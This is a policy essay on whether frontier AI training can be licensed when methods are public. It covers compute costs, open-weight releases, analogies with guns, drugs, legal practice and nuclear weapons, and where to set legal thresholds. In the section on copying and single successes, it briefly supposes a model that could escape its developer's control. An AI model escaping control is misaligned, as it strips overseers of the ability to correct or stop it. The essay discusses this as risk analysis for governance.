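# Licensing frontier AI training when the methods are public

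## What a training licence would restrict, and what is already public

A licensing regime for frontier AI would make it illegal to train the largest AI models without the government's permission. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A training run is the computation that produces a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers the model learns from data. People who propose licences for such runs usually have in mind older licences, such as those required to sell guns, make medicines or practise law. Training differs awkwardly from those trades in that much of the method is already on the internet.

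A company that has read the papers, copied the code and raised several hundred million dollars may want to train a model as strong as the best on sale. The government can't withdraw the papers, but it can forbid the computation. It can enforce that ban only if the computation requires things that are hard to get or hard to hide. Anyone designing a licence therefore has to know which ingredients are public, which ones a few laboratories keep to themselves, and what the rest costs.

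### How developers make a frontier model

Training a model takes data, algorithms and computing power. The data are mostly text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The algorithms include the architecture (the arrangement of calculations that turns an input into an output) and the procedure for adjusting the weights. Specialised chips supply the computing power, or compute. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. Know-how here means the algorithms, code, data recipes and practical skill needed to train a model, published or not.

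*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, provides a real example of the stages. It documents six models, the largest of which has 375 billion weights. That model is a "mixture of experts", in which a router sends each token to a small share of the weights, so the model uses only about 23 billion of them for any one token.

Pre-training came first and took most of the compute. The team trained a new network to predict the next token across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. A shorter stage, mid-training, continued this on another 1.9 trillion tokens, chosen more carefully, and extended the length of text the model can handle at once from about 8,000 tokens to about 512,000. Reinforcement learning followed. The model attempted tasks in a software sandbox, with a search engine or with a simulated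 user. A checking program scored each result, and the training procedure adjusted the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The team did this separately for five fields, such as search and scientific reasoning, merged the five specialists into one model within minutes, and used worked demonstrations to fill the remaining gaps. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), also trained specialists but combined them by distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

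Release is the last stage. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model.

A rule of thumb gives the training compute of such a run. Each token costs about six operations per active weight: two to compute the prediction and four to work out how the weights should change. For the largest K2-Horizon model that makes

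6 × 23.6 billion weights × 17.0 trillion tokens ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The sum leaves out reinforcement learning, which used to be negligible. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says that everything after pre-training once made up roughly one per cent of the total, and cites industry estimates of 10 to 20 per cent by mid-2025, with more expected.

### What each kind of control can stop

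Debates about "licensing AI" often run together four legal instruments that act at different moments.

| Instrument | What it is | What a government can stop with it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Official permission without which an activity is illegal, and which the state can refuse or withdraw | The training run, before it starts or partway through |
| Permit | Permission for one facility or project, such as a data centre | Building or operating that site, but not a run on chips elsewhere |
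| Reporting duty | An obligation to tell the government about an activity that needs no permission | Nothing directly; officials learn of the run and may use other powers |
| Release approval | Permission to offer a finished model to users | Sale or publication, after the weights already exist |

A compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies, can serve any of the four, but so far lawmakers have mostly attached it to the milder duties. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first such threshold in force, and that the European Union's AI Act has another. The thresholds triggered duties such as reporting and evaluation, but neither text required permission to train a model. President Trump has since revoked the order.

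Under release approval alone, the company in the example could finish its model and use it internally indefinitely without asking anyone, and the model file could be stolen before any approval was sought. Outsiders also see least of internal use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies systems that AI companies run only for themselves as a gap in public knowledge. Of the four instruments, only a training licence applies to the training run itself, wherever it takes place, so it depends most on officials being able to find out that a run is happening.

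### What anyone can download

Of the public methods, architectures spread fastest. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses an attention mechanism from the Chinese company Moonshot AI in 36 of its 48 layers, along with Moonshot's method for passing information between layers and DeepSeek's method for balancing work among experts. All of these were in published papers. DeepSeek's report gives the equations of its new architecture and describes how its engineers made the chips compute and communicate at the same time.

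Training software is also public. K2-Horizon's developers released the framework they used for pre-training and a separate one for reinforcement learning. Nvidia offers another framework, Megatron Core. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) cites it in describing further training of DeepSeek-V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips. The developers on that project started from finished, publicly available weights, so they skipped pre-training, the most expensive stage.

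Some developers publish in the hope that others will copy them. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a 250-billion-weight Korean model, presents its recipe as one that countries could follow if the big laboratories serve their languages badly. The K2-Horizon release is the most extensive, with 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 intermediate versions of the models, the logs of 58 training runs and 17 code repositories.

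The published account also describes the problems the team had during training. At one point in the largest run, the error measure jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team restarted from the latest saved copy and repeatedly hit the same spike. Going back about 3,500 steps got the run past it, but new spikes appeared a little further on. In all, the team rolled pre-training back 40 times. Engineers used to learn how to handle such problems only by working in a large laboratory. Practical skill is therefore no longer wholly secret, though the team gained this experience at 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fortieth of the 10²⁶ that California legislators chose in 2024 to define the next generation of frontier models.

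### What laboratories keep to themselves

Data mixtures are the most obvious omission. According to *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), most open-weight releases leave the training text, filtering steps and full recipe undisclosed or only partly documented. The DeepSeek-V4 report, for example, spends about eight pages on architecture and less than one on how the company assembled more than 32 trillion tokens. In a separate model card, DeepSeek sorts the pre-training data into public and licensed. A competitor learns almost nothing from that about which sources to use, in what proportions, or what to discard.

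The results of failed experiments are harder to see from outside. A laboratory tries many designs at small scale and publishes the one that worked, so readers of the paper don't have to try the others. In theory, this should let followers spend less on experiments. The research group Epoch AI tested the idea by comparing final training runs with total research computing at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. It used the documents they filed before listing their shares. MiniMax's figures fit the theory, but Z.ai's do not. Epoch calls the evidence inconclusive, which seems right because the whole comparison covers only three companies.

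The newest methods of the leading closed laboratories are largely unpublished. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a long research paper. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), it withheld GPT-4's architecture, hardware, training compute and dataset construction, and has documented later models in scattered launch posts and safety documents. The engineering of its largest clusters, including how to keep a training run going across far more chips than any university owns, is also known mostly to the people who have done it.

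*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, since the team revised many of the questions and added companies. But some firms did disclose less on the same question. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave its training compute in 2024 and withheld it a year later. Companies that release their model weights can also score poorly. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which all publish open-weight models, averaged 30.

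Secrecy of this kind delays imitation, though it is hard to say for how long. Knowing that a method works is a large part of knowing how to do it. OpenAI released o1, the first of its models to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The following July, Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote that practically every other frontier company had replicated the approach.

### What a team could rebuild from the Kimi K3 report

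Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), published in July with the model's weights, is a fair test of how much a reader can learn from a good report. The model has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for each token. According to Diogenes's inventory, *Kimi K3 — Research Notes*, the report is 47 pages long and the release includes six code repositories, among them the attention software and the sandbox platform that Moonshot used for reinforcement learning.

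The programmer Tim Rots has already reimplemented the Kimi K3 architecture from Moonshot's report, in *Kimi K3 — a from-scratch implementation* (2026). He had to infer nine settings that the report's main specification table left open. His version has 2.778 trillion weights, of which 104.1 billion are active; Moonshot states 2.78 trillion and 104.2 billion. He then trained a miniature version with about 20 million weights on some 48,000 documents, and it learned as expected.

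Rots could not train the full model or reproduce any of its test scores because, he notes, the training text and Moonshot's in-house tests are private, and training at cluster scale was outside his project. He built and checked many of the pieces that spread a run over many chips, but did not assemble them into a working system. A funded team could finish that job with help from Moonshot's own code. The data would be a much bigger problem, because the team would have to collect its own text and find its own mixture by experiment. The result would be a model related to Kimi K3, but nobody could promise its quality in advance.

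Moonshot reports that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much from its compute as its predecessor did. This is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let developers reach the same capability with less compute. The company credits the gain to the new architecture together with better training and data recipes, so someone who copies only the published architecture cannot count on getting the full gain.

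A company that only wants to use Moonshot's K3 has no reason to rebuild it. It can download the weights, subject to stricter copyright terms than those on the code, and run them on the 64 or more chips recommended by Kimi (2026), Moonshot's product site. A training licence would restrict the training of the next model, not this use of K3, which by Moonshot's own account still trailed the best closed models when it came out.

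### What a frontier run costs, and who can pay

The most expensive training run known by July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* takes these figures, in 2023 dollars, from Epoch AI's database. They are rough and cover only models whose cost Epoch could estimate. They include a run's electricity and the wear on its chips, but not the full price of the cluster. A newcomer has to buy or rent that cluster, so it needs far more money at the start than these figures suggest.

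Staff and experiments add to the cost. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI attributed 47 to 67 per cent of the cost of developing a frontier model to hardware, 29 to 49 per cent to research staff and only 2 to 6 per cent to energy. It expected the largest runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend held. Spending at the frontier is still rising. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's compute bill is growing fourfold a year.

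Thousands of organisations could, however, afford the final training run for a model on the scale of K2-Horizon, which takes 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips reach 40 per cent of that speed in practice, the run takes around 1.7 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of three dollars per chip-hour, it costs about five million dollars, excluding salaries, experiments and discarded work.

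Very few developers could afford a frontier training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American firms in 2025. The Chinese candidates are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai, though it is less clear that each of them could afford one. Ten to fifteen developers worldwide is a reasonable guess for late 2026. The number of models they produce is larger and rising quickly. Epoch AI identifies Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP. By extrapolation, it expects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

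## Testing the comparison with guns, drugs and legal practice

Supporters of a training licence argue that published methods are no obstacle to licensing, because the state already licenses other activities that rely on public knowledge. Anyone can read the law in a library, but only licensed lawyers may argue a client's case. Chemistry journals publish syntheses of drugs that are illegal to make without permission. Gunsmithing books explain how to build a rifle, but a shop still needs a licence to sell one. In each case the state restricts the activity but not the knowledge, and hardly anyone thinks the licences are pointless because the information is public.

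The comparison with guns, drugs and legal practice is a sound reply to the claim that control is hopeless once knowledge is public, but it doesn't show that a training licence would work. Each of the older licences depends on controlling something other than knowledge, such as a part, an ingredient or a public act, and some of these are much easier to control than others.

### Guns

US federal gun law puts most of its duties on businesses. Anyone who makes, imports or sells guns as a business needs a federal licence. Licensed makers and importers must engrave a serial number on the frame or receiver, the main structural part of the gun. Dealers keep records of their sales and run background checks on buyers. When police recover a gun, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) can use the number and the records to trace who sold it and to whom.

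These duties don't cover gun designs, and whether the government may restrict files for printing guns is a separate dispute about free speech. The duties also don't apply to people who make guns for themselves. They need not put serial numbers on those guns because the marking rules bind only licensed businesses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025).

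That exemption matters more as building a gun gets easier. Some people print parts, and others buy a kit containing an unfinished frame. Sellers used to ship these kits without a serial number or a background check because ATF did not yet count them as firearms. A buyer could assemble Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit in about 20 minutes with common tools, according to the Federalist Society's summary of the later court case. ATF counts about 45,240 suspected home-made guns recovered from potential crime scenes between 2016 and 2021.

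In 2022 ATF issued a rule that treated a kit as a firearm if the buyer could "readily" complete it. To judge this, officials weigh factors including the time, skill, equipment and expense involved, and they may also consider the templates, tools and instructions that the seller supplies. Gun makers and others sued, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. Justice Gorsuch reasoned that "weapon" describes a thing people make for a purpose, so it can cover an unfinished object whose purpose is obvious. The statute also expressly covers starter guns, and some kits take no more work to complete than a starter gun takes to convert.

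The ruling was narrow because the challengers had contested the rule as a whole, so the government needed to show only that some kits fell within the statute. The Court left disputes over particular products for later and did not decide whether the rule was constitutional. In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas, Reed O'Connor, held that key parts of the same rule were unconstitutionally vague and violated the right to bear arms. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic…* (2026) reports that his order protects only the company Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group.

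Someone designing a training licence should expect the same fight over nearly finished products. An open-weight model is a kind of kit, and the developers who adapted DeepSeek-V4 to Huawei's chips started from one. A FLOP threshold is at least not vague, but if the law counts only the new operations a developer performs, a strong model built from an open-weight one could stay far below it. If the law instead covers models that someone could "readily" turn into more dangerous ones, officials will need a clearer test than ATF's eight factors.

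### Drugs and their ingredients

A US company that manufactures a controlled drug such as amphetamine must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration. Illegal producers don't register, so governments also restrict the supplies they need to buy. The main targets are precursors, the chemicals that become part of the drug. For methamphetamine, the usual precursors have been ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are also used in ordinary cold medicines.

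In mid-1995 US authorities shut down suppliers that were diverting these chemicals to methamphetamine producers. Dobkin and Nicosia measured the consequences in *The War on Drugs* (2009). The recovery times below come from *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (Giommoni, Jepsen and Murray, 2025), a systematic review that includes Dobkin and Nicosia's study.

| Measure | Change after the 1995 action | Return to near the earlier level |
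|---|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled | About 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90 to 20 per cent | Within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50 per cent | Within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell 35 per cent | Within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50 per cent | Within 18 months |

Use among people under arrest fell by 55 per cent, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial drop in property or violent crime. Producers still knew how to make the drug, but losing an ingredient severely disrupted the market for some months before they found other sources.

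A new federal law on chemical diversion also dates from 1995. Giommoni and colleagues list the law and the closures as separate successes, each with a fall of about half in Californian hospital admissions. The two estimates probably describe partly the same fall, and if so, the closures contributed less to it than the table suggests.

Across the 26 studies in the review, 14 of the 37 interventions worked. Both actions against rogue companies worked, as did five of the ten rules aimed at wholesale trade, but only seven of the 25 aimed at retail sales did. Even the retail rules that worked sometimes had little effect on the wider drug market. After Mississippi began to require a prescription for pseudoephedrine in 2010, police seizures of illegal laboratories fell by 50 to 77 per cent, depending on the study, but the price of methamphetamine did not change. The rule had closed small laboratories,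 but large producers had never bought their ingredients from pharmacies.

Imports reduced the effect of the controls. In one study in the review, Freylejer and Orr estimated that US controls raised the cost of making methamphetamine at home by 114 to 190 per cent. Buyers switched to Mexican supply, which offset 62 to 83 per cent of the price rise the controls would otherwise have caused. Czech producers likewise got their chemicals from neighbouring countries after the Czech Republic tightened its rules.

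The effects of chemical controls on cocaine lasted longer. In 2006 the United States regulated sodium permanganate, a chemical used in processing the drug. Cocaine prices doubled, past-year use fell by about a third, and the studies found little recovery over the following five to eight years. Giommoni and colleagues think that cocaine and heroin producers have fewer substitute chemicals and can't move as easily. They also want the result confirmed in other countries, which get their cocaine from South America too and should have felt the same shortage. Seven of the 26 studies had a high risk that something other than the regulation had influenced the figures.

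Specialised chips are the equivalent of precursor chemicals in frontier training. The drug evidence favours controls on large suppliers over checks on small purchases, and it suggests that any shortage will fade as developers find foreign suppliers or learn to manage with less. A delay of 18 months would still be valuable in AI, where most frontier companies copied OpenAI's reasoning method in under a year. But foreign open-weight models are far easier to import than methamphetamine, because they can be downloaded, while each new consignment of the drug has to be smuggled across a border.

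### Legal practice

A lawyer's licence mainly covers representing other people in court and, in most of the United States, giving them legal advice for pay. Anyone may study law, teach it or write about it without a licence, and people may usually represent themselves. The restriction works, which may seem odd because practising law requires no scarce materials and the licensed profession is huge.

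Licensing lawyers works best in court, where an unlicensed advocate must appear before a judge. The court can check the list of admitted lawyers, and the other side has good reason to complain. Licensing works less well in private. An unlicensed consultant who fills in immigration forms for cash may carry on for years, until an application fails and the client finds out why.

Medicine has a comparable checkpoint, where private insurers do much of the enforcement without intending to. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that insurers pay for treatments from recognised providers and for drugs on approved lists, so a company selling an unapproved medicine would struggle to get paid.

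Training a model doesn't involve an outsider like the judge who sees a lawyer's work or the patient who takes a drug. The developer deals with a chip seller, an electricity supplier and perhaps a cloud company that rents out computers. These suppliers can see that someone is using a lot of equipment, but not necessarily what for. Customers see the finished model only if the developer releases it.

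### Nuclear weapons

Guns and legal advice cannot do the kind of damage that worries most supporters of training licences, but nuclear weapons can. Much of the physics behind nuclear weapons has been public for decades. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. By 1967 they had a credible design. In 1979 the US government tried and failed to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

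The Livermore physicists lacked plutonium. A bomb needs either plutonium, which takes reactors and reprocessing plants to produce, or highly enriched uranium, which takes large enrichment plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency therefore concentrates on the material. Its inspectors measure stocks, seal containers and compare the records with what they find. For planning purposes, the agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb.

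Eight decades after the first nuclear test, only nine states have nuclear weapons. Material controls are only part of the reason, since alliances, treaties and the fear of retaliation also discouraged states from building them. The controls have not always worked. Iraq hid a large enrichment effort from inspectors until its defeat in 1991, and North Korea left the non-proliferation treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

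Advanced chips resemble fissile material in that few plants can make them, but in other ways they are harder to control. Weapons-grade uranium has almost no civilian uses, so an unaccounted-for kilogram is suspicious in itself, while companies buy AI chips by the hundred thousand for ordinary work. The same chips can also train one model after another, whereas plutonium in one warhead is unavailable for another. Physics keeps the amount of plutonium in a bomb within a fairly narrow range, but no known scientific law fixes how much compute a given capability requires, and algorithmic progress keeps lowering that amount.

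### How frontier training scores

Four conditions seem to explain where these controls hold. It helps if the activity needs an input that is scarce or hard to hide, if few people or organisations can do it, if somebody with a reason to report it can see it happen, and if society can tolerate the cases that get through.

| Activity | Scarce or visible input | Few actors | Detectable act | Tolerable leakage |
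|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making and selling guns | Weak, since kits and printers can replace factory parts | No | Shop sales yes, home building no | Accepted in practice, at a cost in lives |
| Making illegal drugs | Varies by drug, better for cocaine than methamphetamine | Few large chemical suppliers, many producers | Wholesale trade yes, production no | Accepted in practice, at a cost in lives |
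| Practising law | None | No | Yes in court, often not in private | Yes |
| Building nuclear weapons | Strong | Yes | Usually, though Iraq hid its programme for years | Hardly any |
| Training frontier models | Strong at the frontier, weak well below it | Yes, for now | Partly | Doubtful |

A control can work without meeting all four conditions. Licensing lawyers works without a scarce input or a small number of actors, because courts can see the act and a bad will or a botched visa application harms few people. With nuclear weapons, a single failure is a disaster, so the other conditions have to be very strong. The less leakage a society can bear, the more it needs from the other conditions. If supporters of training licences are right about the danger, frontier training is much closer to nuclear weapons than to guns, drugs and legal practice, the usual comparisons.

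Frontier training does well on the input. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, on H100 chips working at 40 per cent of full speed, takes

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

To finish in 90 days, a developer needs about 32,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. That many chips are hard to buy without being noticed, especially when so few companies make them. K2-Horizon's largest run would need fewer than 800 over the same period. Many universities and mid-sized companies could rent that many, so this advantage shrinks quickly as a legislature lowers the threshold.

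The small number of developers also favours licensing, since perhaps ten to fifteen worldwide can pay for a frontier training run. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that drug approval itself depends on an industry of manageable size. In 2024 they saw rising costs pushing small AI developers out and better algorithms letting them back in, and both trends continue.

Detection is the weakest of these three. Carpenter and Ezell note that a large run may be visible to the company that supplies the computing power, even if the developer never reports it. This is an advantage over home gun-making, but only when the supplier is separate from the developer, and the largest AI companies increasingly run their own data centres. The chips that train a model can also serve one to customers, so an outsider who sees a busy data centre can't tell whether training is under way. Runs in other countries are even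 harder to see, and a national licence gives officials no authority over them.

### Copying and the single success

Leakage is where the comparison with licensed trades breaks down, for two reasons.

Model weights can be copied without limit once they exist. Each batch of methamphetamine needs more precursor and each gun needs another frame, so the authorities have a chance to intervene every time one is made, but a model needs its training compute only once. Stored at one byte each, Kimi K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running a copy still takes chips, and Moonshot recommends at least 64, so governments keep some influence over use. But 64 chips are much easier to find than 32,000. A training licence therefore has to work before the weights exist. It also has to cover how the developer guards them afterwards, since a thief can copy the file without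 a licence or a training cluster.

The other difference is that one model trained without a licence may be enough to cause serious harm. Harm from drugs rises roughly with the amount people take, so a control that stops half the supply prevents roughly half the harm. Some of the dangers people fear from AI work the same way, such as fraud, which grows with the number of fraudsters who use a model. But if a model could help a small group make a pandemic virus, or could itself escape its developer's control, then stopping nine such models out of ten might not help much.

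Preventing every illegal run would require very high compliance. Suppose that twelve developers are capable of a frontier run and that each has a 95 per cent chance of obeying the law in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is 0.95¹², or about 54 per cent, which leaves a 46 per cent chance of at least one illegal run. With 99 per cent compliance, that chance falls to 11 per cent. Over 200 separate runs, however, even 99 per cent compliance leaves an 87 per cent chance of at least one breach. These figures are only an illustration, because real developers differ and influence each other's decisions. By comparison, a drug agency that stopped 95 per cent of illegal production would be considered exceptionally successful.

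An illegal training run leads to catastrophe only if the model is dangerous and somebody misuses it or loses control of it, in a world that may have prepared defences. Carpenter and Ezell warn against choosing the strictest possible rule merely because someone can imagine the end of the world, and they want regulators to consider humanity's likely response. Delay also has value if people use the time to prepare. Giommoni and colleagues make a similar point about drugs, where even a temporary shortage kept many people out of hospital. A training licence that some developers evade could therefore still be worth having, because it could delay dangerous models and reduce their number even if it didn't prevent them entirely.

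### The objection from radio licences

Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses use of the airwaves in the United States, from 2013 to 2017. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he draws on that experience to argue against licences for large AI models. The FCC oversees more than three million licences, which Wheeler thinks began as a way to serve the public and ended up protecting the companies that held them. Broadcasters got the government to weaken or drop their duties to provide fairness and diversity, but kept the privilege of excluding competitors. He expects AI licences to protect their holders too, and notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was himself asking for licences.

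This applies only partly to AI training. Spectrum licences have to exclude people because two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other. Training runs don't, so a government could license every applicant that meets the conditions. But meeting the conditions will cost money, and an established company with a legal department will find them easier to meet than a newcomer will. Incumbents would also have a strong incentive to lobby for more conditions. The problem is worse if licensing works as intended, because it then limits frontier training to a few firms and gives them more political influence.

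Wheeler also objects that pirates could evade licensing. In one case the FCC shut down an illegal radio station that consisted of a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He expects "pirate AI" to be just as easy, because open models are free and anyone can modify them. He cites a leaked Google memo, whose writer thought training and experimentation now took only "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop".

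Pirate radio is an odd example for Wheeler's purpose. The FCC uses direction-finding vans to trace pirate stations by their signals, and the stations that survive are weaker than the licensed ones. Spectrum licensing works well enough despite them. The laptop in the memo can adjust a small existing model, but it can't perform 10²⁶ operations in any useful time. The pirates Wheeler describes would therefore be operating far below the threshold for a frontier licence, at a scale nobody had proposed to restrict.

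Wheeler's point about open models has also grown stronger. In 2024 he could call them smaller and less powerful than the leading closed models, but the open model Kimi K3 is not small. Since a training licence can't restrict models that have already been released, Wheeler is right that the law needs rules on harmful uses of AI, whoever trained it. He compares these to the FCC's technical standards, which applied even to a talking Elmo doll because it gave off a weak radio signal. Such rules are compatible with a training licence, but they punish harm after it happens or require safer products, which is little help against a model whose first serious misuse could do irreversible harm.

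### The comparison with drug approval

Many proposals for AI licences take the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as their model. The psychologist Gary Marcus, for instance, asked Congress in 2023 for an FDA-like regime for AI. Carpenter and Ezell, who examined the idea in detail, call the FDA's method "approval regulation". The regulator requires a company to run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go on to the next stage. Companies take the tests seriously because the regulator can refuse approval. Drug companies also develop new products continually, which gives them good reason to maintain a good relationship with the regulator.

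The method depends on circumstances that took most of a century to develop. Officials know which companies are developing drugs and can follow the clinical trials as they happen. They also know the usual ways a drug can do harm, such as liver damage, and can use trials on many patients to estimate how often such harms occur. A drug that fails its trials poses no danger to anyone while it stays in storage.

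Carpenter and Ezell found little of this in frontier AI. Nobody has a settled list of what could go wrong, let alone the probabilities. A model may behave better in a test than in use. Unlike a failed drug, an unreleased model could still cause harm, because someone may steal the weights. They judge the largest obstacles to be that testing rules and restrictions on development would be hard to enforce, and that catastrophic risk has no well-established indicators. Even the FDA struggles to enforce some of its requirements. Companies had promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed only 26.

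One reply is that the conditions can improve. The FDA didn't start with its present powers. A 1906 law only let federal officials inspect medicines already on the market and remove bad ones. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and companies have had to prove that their drugs work since 1962. Weaker foreign rules didn't weaken the American ones either. European drug regulators started out laxer but moved towards the American standard, and many observers now think they are stricter. Carpenter and Ezell accept that AI regulators could also learn gradually, starting with reporting duties. But they acknowledge that the first severe accident may leave no chance to apply its lessons.

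Another reply is that a training licence doesn't have to copy drug approval. There is no model to test before a run begins, so an official has to decide on other grounds. Some of these are easier to check than a model's dangers: who the applicant is, how much compute it plans to use, and how well it protects its weights. Relying on them avoids part of the measurement problem, but it doesn't help an official decide whether a well-run company with excellent security should train a model more capable than any before it. That may be the most important decision the licensing body makes.

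Carpenter and Ezell raise another difficulty, which arises whatever the grounds for licensing. The FDA approves a particular molecule that stays the same after approval, but developers keep changing their models. They train a model further, connect it to tools, or build a new one with nearly the same design and data, and any of these changes can alter the model's capabilities. A law that requires permission to train has to specify which of them counts as a new training run.

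## Choosing what needs a licence and where to set the compute threshold

A licensing law has to specify which purchases, computations, companies or products are illegal without permission. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) lists three stages that a government could license: acquiring the hardware, training the model and deploying it. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres where OpenAI trains, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model in an approved data centre and another to offer the finished model to customers. More recent proposals would also cover developers themselves once they grow beyond a certain size.

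A legislature can license more than one of these. They differ in how early officials can act and in what gets past them.

### Hardware, training runs and releases

A licence to buy or operate large numbers of AI chips acts earliest, before the developer has settled what to train. It applies to anyone who assembles a big cluster, whatever they say it is for. But it misses a developer that rents from several cloud companies or already owns enough chips, and it burdens companies that only want to serve finished models to customers. (The moratorium on new data centres that Senator Bernie Sanders put before the U.S. Congress (2026) in March would restrict the buildings instead.)

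The size limit for hardware is also awkward to set. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, the capacity of about 100,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of full speed, such a cluster would finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. A company willing to wait 90 days could do the same run on a cluster a third of the size, which the hardware rule would not cover. The order covered that case only because it separately required companies to report the run itself.

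A licence for the training run is required just before the computation starts, whether the developer owns or rents the chips. It also lets the government decide separately on each new model, which matters if the next model may be much more dangerous than the last. But a training run is only one source of capability. Without a new run, a developer can make an existing model more capable by using more computation for each answer, connecting it to better tools or having dozens of copies work together. The small experiments that laboratories use to discover better methods would also stay below any likely threshold.

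Release approval comes last, when officials have a model they can test, but this is too late to prevent internal use or theft. Smith suggests that a deployment licence could carry retroactive conditions on how the developer trained the model and how securely. Companies that hope to sell their models would then have to follow the training rules from the beginning. But a company that wanted a model only for its own research or trading would have no such incentive to follow them.

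If a law requires a licence before training starts, the threshold must be something a developer can estimate by then. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, compares possible thresholds by when someone can first measure them. A developer can estimate training compute while it is still budgeting, but it can test the model's abilities only after training and count users only after release. The law therefore can't use test results or user numbers to decide who must apply, even though both are closer to the harm that legislators worry about.

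Bommasani and colleagues also ask whether outsiders can check the figure. They point to an earlier AI law in New York that let companies decide whether its rules covered them, which led to widespread non-compliance. Outsiders can repeat a test of a model's abilities fairly easily, but to check training compute they need information from whoever runs the computers.

### Carnegie's case for regulating the company

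In their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules for frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models. Their sample wording uses an illustrative threshold of $1 billion, and covers anyone who spent more than that on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They take no position on how strict the duties should be, so their argument would fit either a licence or a mere reporting duty.

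Ball and Ramakrishnan argue partly that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The governor vetoed it that September, the same month OpenAI released o1-mini, a much smaller version of o1 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold.

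They also describe dangers that don't come from any single model. A company might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might own one model that is very capable of acting autonomously but has no dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Neither may be alarming alone, but the two together could be. Similarly, American law regulates many banks and insurers as companies because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky.

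Licensing the company rather than each training run could also allow conditions on how it protects unpublished know-how, which a licence for one run would reach only indirectly. The licence would cover experiments and internal use between large runs as well. The drawback is that officials would no longer decide on each model. Just as a licensed bank doesn't ask permission for every loan, a licensed AI developer might not need permission to train a model far more capable than its last one, unless the licence required it.

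Bommasani and colleagues are sceptical of thresholds based on company size. DeepSeek showed that a fairly small firm can build an influential model, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also look small by number of employees. A huge retailer that is only experimenting with AI would look large. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only spending on frontier AI, which solves the problem with the retailer but only partly solves the one with DeepSeek. At three dollars an H100-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs roughly $210 million. A company with a modest staff and few failed experiments could do one such run and still spend well under $1 billion that year.

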